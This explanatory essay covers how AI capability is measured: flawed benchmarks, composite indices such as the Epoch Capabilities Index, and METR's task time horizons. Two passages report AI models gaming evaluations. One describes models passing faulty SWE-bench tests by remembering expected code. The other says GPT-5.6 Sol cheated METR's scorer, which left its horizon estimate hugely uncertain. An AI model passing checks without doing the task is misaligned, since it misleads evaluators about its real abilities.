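Faulty questions can make a system look less capable than it is. If the answer key is wrong for 20% of a test's questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores about 80%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The 2025 score of about 5% and the 2026 score of 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the benchmark. The correction can't account for most of the rise, but it could easily affect comparisons between models a few points apart.

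SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A system solves a problem if its code passes tests it hasn't seen. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who hadn't seen the expected code might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These models could pass a faulty test by remembering the expected code, so a score above 84% might be evidence of contamination rather than skill. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had audited the ones most likely to be faulty.

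Scoring rules can change the results even when every question is sound. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a system operates a computer. Its results table labels these partial scores, meaning a system can earn credit for an unfinished task, but the main text gives only the percentages.

Suppose a test has ten tasks with ten steps each. One system completes seven steps of every task, while another finishes five tasks and completes no steps of the other five. With partial credit, the first system scores 70% and the second 50%. If only finished tasks count, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. No formula can convert one kind of score into the other, because the result depends on how the completed steps are spread across tasks. Which score to use depends on whether partly finished work is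 useful, as it is when sorting an inbox but not when making a payment.

### Whether the tests agree

Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity for only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed. One way to get such evidence is to check that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together (convergent validity) and that scores on tests of different abilities are less closely related (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* recommends checking for both before trusting a collection of benchmarks to estimate an ability.

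The figures below allow a rough check. All come from OpenAI's announcement except those in the last column, which use the official ARC-AGI-3 harness.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 57.2% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 63.8% | 89.2% | About 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Not given | 92.5% | 7.8% |
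| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 63.6% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

Of the four models, Astra ranks first on FrontierMath but last on Humanity's Last Exam, although both are expert exams. Opus 5 ranks last on FrontierMath and second on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Four models are too few for a proper analysis, and some of the gaps are small. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the two exams as measures of the same "knowledge", or to assume that a model good at advanced mathematics will also be good at learning unfamiliar games.

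### Keeping a series going for years

AI systems saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in about 14 months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to near-perfect in less than six months with one harness, but still have room to improve with the other. Tracking progress over five or ten years will require many tests and some way to connect them.

Giving the same models both an old test and its replacement may not provide a way to convert scores between them. Three of the models above scored between 89% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2 but between about 8% and 30% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the three on ARC-AGI-2 and worst on ARC-AGI-3, so no conversion that keeps the models in the same order could fit these results. The tests also measure different things, since ARC-AGI-2 counts correct answers and ARC-AGI-3 compares numbers of moves. The next ARC-AGI test may measure something different again, because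 the foundation is considering how to evaluate self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

A better link between an old test and its replacement would require the replacement to test the same skill and be ready while the old test still has headroom, so that many models get middling scores on both. Evaluators would also have to keep the same harness, or run each model on both the old and new harnesses for a while. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both of its harnesses.

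A simpler record would give the date when a system first reached a certain score on a fixed version of a test, using a stated harness. These dates don't measure the distance between milestones, but they remain meaningful after the test is saturated.

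## Combining many benchmarks into one number

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so it can continue to track progress after individual benchmarks stop being useful. A plain average would be misleading because models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. An old model might average 80% on easy benchmarks while a much better one averages 40% on hard ones. Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together.

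### Item response theory

The theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope *a* sets how fast that chance changes as the gap between ability and difficulty widens. With a slope of 1, someone one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance, someone two units above has an 88% chance, and someone one unit below has a 27% chance.

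The same formula is simpler when written with log-odds:

ln(odds) = *a*(θ − *b*)

Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the formula reproduces the actual results as closely as possible. The estimates depend on each other, since a question counts as hard if able people fail it and people count as able if they answer hard questions. The computer can still estimate both because there are far more answers than unknowns. If 1,000 students answer 50 questions, they produce 50,000 answers, but there are only 1,100 unknowns, since each student has one ability and each question has a difficulty and a slope.

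### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of this method to AI, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. Model *m* has a capability *C*<sub>m</sub>, benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*<sub>b</sub> and a slope α<sub>b</sub>, and the predicted score is:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

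They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The formula doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

Epoch AI now uses the method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its staff helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

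A small example shows how the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. A third model has taken both tests and provides the link:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Give both benchmarks a slope of 1 and set the easy one's difficulty to 0.

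1. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals the difficulty, 0.
2. The middle model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it 2 units higher.
3. The middle model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark must be 1 unit above it, at 3.
4. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above 3, at 4.

This works only if the slopes are right. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and the new model at 3. A single linking model isn't enough to determine the slopes, so the index needs many models that have each been tested on several benchmarks.

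Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. For a model's expected score to go from 20% to 80%, its index score must rise by about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and by about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

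The combined number also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Developers may publish only their best scores, so Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself. Developers may also train with particular benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI says can still inflate scores, perhaps more so for models whose weights anyone can download.

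### The zero, the unit and the size of a step

The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, and somebody has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

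It is less clear whether equal steps mean equal gains. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Both rises do multiply the odds of success by the same factor, which on ARC-AGI is e<sup>2.1</sup>, or about 8, but this is because Epoch AI chose a formula with that property. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

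He is largely right. If the scale were stretched so that every point above 150 became two points, the hardest benchmarks would need slopes half as steep, but the formula would still fit almost as well. This is because each benchmark has its own slope and covers a fairly short part of the scale. The data are therefore much better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them.

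Familiar models can at least give the distances some meaning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, which puts o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who has used all three can judge whether that seems right, though their impressions will be vague and will also reflect speed and price.

### The record from GPT-4 to late 2026

Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so adding a new model or benchmark can change the scores of older models. The table compares two editions of these scores, one that includes models up to December 2025 and one from September 2026. The brackets give the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

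| Model | Released | Earlier edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) |
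| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Not yet released | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |

Most revisions are about a point or less, which is small compared with the progress since 2023 but enough to reverse a close ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one. Scores for old models are more uncertain. In the earlier edition, GPT-4's range was 114.6 to 132.7, so the data couldn't rule out that it was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two fixed models have no range because the other models' ranges are measured relative to them.

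GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September 2026. Its score was 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 167 on Epoch AI's page for the model that month. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by November its score was 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it with 174.

Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian model for calculating scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

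### Whether progress sped up

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It found the date by fitting two joined straight lines to the best scores over time and choosing the meeting point that gave the best fit. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues found the same date and estimated that the later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one.

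They had also tested the method on invented data. When they made progress suddenly double in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they kept progress steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were. Their threshold for declaring an acceleration was a ratio of 2, and the real data fell just short. The spacing problem also matters, because stretching the upper part of the scale would create an acceleration by itself.

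The index has some outside support. A separate series from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Something probably changed in 2024, but the evidence for the exact month and factor is weaker.

Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate from September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the reasoning feature. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra, using the score of 167, is about 16 points a year.

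Fable 5.2 is the exception so far. Its score of 174 is roughly five months ahead of the trend, since adding 14 points a year to Fable 5's score gives about 168 for November 2026. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, the same gap as between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it came after 15 months instead of 29. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Forecasters who extend the trend also have to decide whether to change its slope.

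### The g factor in people

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's scores on mental tests follow this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with the g factor.

A short formula gives the strength of such a factor. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the largest common component explains this share of the variance:

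share = [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Ten unrelated tests give 10%, which means there is no common factor worth the name. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 give 55%.

The share of variation that one factor explains depends on who takes the tests. Hernández-Orallo (2019) reports in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. With ten tests, those figures would give shares of 80% and 52%. One proposed explanation is that scores in the abler group varied less, which left less variation for any factor to explain. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in game-playing programs and very simple artificial agents but didn't find it. His results didn't clearly support the opposite pattern either.

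### The search for a common factor in AI

Several early studies applied these methods to language models:

- Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that three factors fitted the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.
- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used around 100 public models. One component explained nearly 80% of the variance on standard benchmarks, and three explained about 97%.
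- Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They left open whether it reflects something like intelligence or only acquired knowledge and skill.

These models are now old. The disagreement over whether there is one factor or three may be partly due to the choice of tasks, because adding more tests of one kind makes it easier to find a separate factor for that kind.

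Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, used the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. The second was borderline significant. It was high for models that did well at operating computers and completing office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude.

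Burnham had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could make the common component look stronger than it is. But Ho and colleagues found the same contrast without filling in scores. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

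Newer models have specialities too. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for some subjects, on the same scale as the main index. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's overall score of 166 is a fair summary for someone with no particular task in mind, but a software company would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1, which ranked lower overall.

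Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want all of them. He takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. A high index score would be a good sign for performance on a new kind of task in the deep world, but little guide to it in the contingent world until someone had paid for the relevant training.

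### What a common factor leaves open

Even a very strong common factor might come mostly from the passage of time. Here are six imaginary models and their scores on two tests:

| Year | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10, 15, 20 | 20, 15, 10 |
| 2026 | 80, 85, 90 | 90, 85, 80 |

Within each year, scores on the two tests have a correlation of −1, so the model that does best on one does worst on the other. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.97, and one component explains almost 99% of the variance. That component shows only that developers improved both skills between 2023 and 2026.

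Real benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. But Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period, since models separated by years differ on almost any task. The correlation could be much lower among the leading models at any one time.

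The models are also less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample. Many learned from similar text, some are successive versions of the same product, and their developers track the same benchmarks. Two skills that both improve whenever developers add data and computing power will look like one ability.

A common factor across benchmarks doesn't show that a particular model is general, because it describes how models differ from one another. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics and 20%, 10% and 0% in planning, the correlation is perfect, yet all three are far better at mathematics than at planning. A weakness that all models share has no effect on the analysis, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variance to explain. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. To find out whether one model is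 general, researchers have to examine its own successes and failures, for instance with a characteristic curve.

### When an index changes version

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, averages each model's results on a set of benchmarks. The company therefore has to replace benchmarks when top models score close to the maximum, and each replacement changes what the average measures. For example, a model that scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three tests averages 70%. If the company replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 20%, its average drops to 47%, though the model hasn't changed.

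Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, with harder tests, in January 2026, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50. On version 4.3, introduced in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 53. The top published score therefore fell by 20 points between late 2025 and September 2026, while the Epoch index rose by more than 10. Fable 5.2 then reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That score can safely be compared with the 53 only if both come from the same version.

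Artificial Analysis could repair the series by running old models on each new version, as long as companies still offer those models. Epoch AI's method makes this less necessary, because a harder benchmark gets a higher estimated difficulty. But Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models had scored well yet.

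## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

The research group METR measures capability in minutes and hours, which, unlike points on a composite index, have a meaning outside the measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That time indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, according to METR's public record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

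The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections:

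- 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names
- 97 tasks, mostly from a collection called HCAST, that take between one minute and 30 hours
- 7 research problems in machine learning from a collection called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours

One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, with a target of 30 times its original speed.

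METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

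Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks have a graded score, which the researchers turned into success or failure by setting a threshold at human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Tasks that belong to a group of similar tasks each get less weight, so that a large group doesn't dominate the result.

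For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks.

1. The two horizons are log₂(289/27), or 3.4 doublings, apart.
2. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.
3. The slope is therefore 1.39/3.4, or about 0.41 per doubling.
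4. An 8-minute task is 5.2 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Its log-odds are 5.2 × 0.41 = 2.1, which is a success rate of about 89%.

The same curve predicts 33% success on a 16-hour task. It is an agent characteristic curve that measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which predicted success is 50%, and Zhou and colleagues define ability on each of their 18 scales by the same point on the curve.

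The formula also resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change METR's difficulty estimates for existing tasks, and someone who has never seen the tasks can still understand "two hours of a programmer's work".

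### The record since 2019

The table combines estimates from Kwa and colleagues, METR's public record and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The estimates come from different versions of the test, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
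| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes, later revised to about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes, later revised to 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts and found signs that o1 was less likely than the older GPT-4 to keep repeating an action that hadn't worked. GPT-4 did this in 12 of 31 failures and o1 in only 2 of 32, although o1 gave up too early in 16.

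People who cite these horizons often disagree about how fast they are growing, usually because they use different periods or different tasks:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days |
| 2019 onward | Expanded | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | Original | 165 days |
| 2023 onward | Expanded | 131 days |
| Models from 2024 | Original | 143 days |
| 2024 onward | Expanded | 89 days |
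| Late 2023 to 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | About 70 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The expanded set of 228 tasks belongs to Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives doubling times since 2023 for both the old and new tasks, and the difference suggests that changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

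METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the harness. A trend line starting in 2019 therefore has to combine old and new estimates.

The result for SWE-bench Verified may exaggerate the speed of progress. Its task lengths are estimates of how long programmers familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates understate how long an outsider would take, especially on the easier problems. If so, early models' horizons look too short, which makes later growth look too fast.

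METR corrected its figures on 3 March 2026 after finding a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are another source of error. METR's method treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it is based on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data with this uncertainty included, which widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

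On the original tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR ignores the times of the failed ones. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is because an error that doubles every task length also doubles every horizon, which moves the trend line up without making it steeper. An error that differs between short and long tasks could change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the estimated lengths of the long tasks are too low, and the horizons of recent models have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

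### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the length of task that a model completes half the time, METR needs longer tasks that the model usually fails. By 2026 METR was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, says that METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

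With so few tasks, the estimated horizon is imprecise, as a rough calculation shows. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 19 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/19), or about 11 percentage points. Near the middle of a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about 10 points. An error of 11 points therefore changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about two.

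When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its confidence interval extends down to 5 hours.

Cheating can make the estimate even less certain. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model passed the scorer without properly doing the task. In June 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR can count a cheating run as a failure, which assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, or as a success, which assumes that it could. METR didn't consider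 either end of the range a robust measurement.

Adding longer tasks would be the obvious remedy, but researchers first have to time people doing them. Timing four people on each of six 100-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts for the original paper combined, and many of those people would probably fail or quit.

METR extended the tests and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

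METR also doesn't test every model. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, partly because METR chooses a harness to suit the model and tries it out on a small, separate set of tasks. In August 2026, its record had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. The highest point on the chart may therefore belong to a model that wasn't the most capable at the time.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

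METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Gregory Lewis's warning about natural units applies to this assumption, because a task's difficulty need not increase so regularly with the time it takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line did. It rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

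In that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones, so a small improvement is enough to lengthen a model's horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even an increase from 4 to 15 minutes may reflect little progress.

The models that crossed the flat stretch came out between March 2023 (GPT-4) and December 2024 (o1), so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 could be due to the tasks. The tasks can't explain all of it, because growth continued at about the same pace afterwards. The horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled about every five months, still faster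 than it did from 2019 to early 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the steady line on its chart isn't built into the method. But their results suggest treating the early part of the line as a record of which tasks models could do, rather than a precise measure of how much models had improved. They also found that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and had to use an expert's estimate of their length instead.

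### Horizons in other fields

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity so, as METR itself says, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour piece of mental work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a similar method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. The data for many of these tasks are less robust than for the software tasks, and METR had to adapt the method to less detailed results.

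It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind. If horizons in both fields double every four months, that field will take more than three years to reach software's current level.

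The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that recent models had outperformed the trend since 2024. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. This is useful support from outside METR, but hacking is close to software engineering, so it is weak evidence about whether progress is as fast in work such as teaching or negotiation.

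The evidence for exponential growth in several fields is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single number for AI as a whole. A figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" is incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

### When half the time isn't enough

Critics of the 50% horizon argue that it makes AI look more useful than it is, because people usually need a success rate much higher than 50% before they will delegate work without checking it.

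Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. Extending its curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the curve having exactly the right shape far from the middle, but it shows how much the choice of success rate matters.

METR replies that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar path, but it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks would also have a large effect on that measurement.

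The trend in time horizons is useful for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving. But someone deciding which work to hand over needs the horizon at the success rate that the work requires, which the trend doesn't provide. The trends at different success rates could also diverge. If each new model's success rate fell more gradually with task length than the previous model's, the 50% horizon would grow faster than the 80% horizon.

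Opus 4.5's unusually large ratio might be a sign of this or just noise. In a research note, METR tried giving all the models the same slope, which makes the ratio the same for every model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this predicts held-back results better than fitting a separate slope to each model. Differences between the slopes of individual models therefore aren't very reliable.

A model with a 50% success rate can also have very different chances of success on different tasks. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results. On the others, a user who learned which kinds of task GPT-5 could do would get much better than 50% reliability.

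### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters in two ways. They first rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. That supports the trend, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

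METR then gave models real issues from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the same 5 to 18 ratio applied, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

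Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger in real work. He estimates from AI companies' figures that models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a success rate of 46% in October 2026 on tasks of two to four hours.

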